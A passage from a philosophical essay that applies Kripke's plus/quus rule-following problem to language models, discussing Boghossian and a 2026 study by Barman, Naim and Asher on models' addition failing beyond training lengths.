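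Boghossian concludes that meaning is real but can't be reduced to facts of any other kind. Kripke had called this move "desperate", because it leaves mysterious how a finite mind could be in a state that covers infinitely many cases. Even if Boghossian is right, his view gives an examiner no new way to tell whether a particular system means addition.

### Quus and language models

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply the problem to language models. They argue that because a model's training data is a finite record of how people use words and symbols, it can't determine how the model should continue beyond that record. Doing well on new examples, even ones unlike those in training, adds to the record but doesn't show that the model has acquired the rule.

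Barman and colleagues support this with tests of addition. The models they tested were almost perfect up to the longest numbers in training, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. They also examined six remedies from earlier work. Many of these extended the range, some by a lot, but the sudden collapse remained. They would attribute a gradual decline to memory or precision, but they take a collapse as a sign that the models learned patterns tied to the range of their training.

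The collapse may well show that, but it doesn't follow from Kripke's problem, although they suggest it does when they say that plus and quus predict it. The problem applies just as much to a system that never fails a test, and to people, who don't go wrong at the first sum longer than any they have met. Kripke's sceptic asks what makes one continuation correct. Why a model stops giving sums is an ordinary scientific question, and the answer may simply be that the text runs past the positions covered in training.

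Barman and colleagues propose testing the abilities they think a rule requires. One test uses 214 school maths problems, each paired with a version that has a different story and different numbers. The model has to write the general formula behind the first problem and apply it to the second. Another test checks whether a fixed procedure stays reliable as the model repeats it more. Unlike a single score, these tests can separate a model that can't find the formula from one that finds it and then miscalculates. But they are finite too, so by the researchers' own argument a perfect score wouldn't prove that the model has the rule.

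They also doubt that correction by a community can help here, because other people keep correcting a speaker, while a model under test is judged against a fixed list of past judgments. This describes a benchmark fairly, but an examiner could ask further questions, as a teacher would.

### If nobody passes at every size

Every person and every computer fails to add numbers correctly beyond some length. Premise 3 of the uniformity argument is that a system that has learned the rule applies it equally well to short and long numbers. If this means numbers of every length, then no person or computer has ever learned addition. Someone could accept that conclusion, but the argument would then no longer distinguish language models from people.

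A defender can limit the premise to numbers that the system has the means to handle. The length at which the system fails then isn't enough to show that it lacks the rule, because the reason it fails also matters. A useful test is to give the system more room to work without changing its procedure. People can add longer numbers if they have more paper, and Python can if it has more memory. Someone who followed the original quus would still answer 5 to 68 + 57, however much paper they had.

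Boghossian's tortoise example shows that extra help may supply the ability a system lacks. Blank paper clearly adds only room to work, because it contains no arithmetic. Adding a 33rd column to the 32-bit adder is a less clear case, because each column has the sums of two bits built in. Teaching a pupil a step they had left out clearly changes the procedure.

The sceptic can still say that a person with more paper will start to quadd at some greater length. But the same doubt applies to every person and machine, so it is no reason to deny that one system follows the rule. It also doesn't undermine the evidential version of the uniformity argument, which depends only on how well different explanations predict a system's answers. If two explanations differ only for numbers that no one could ever add, no answer will be evidence for one over the other.
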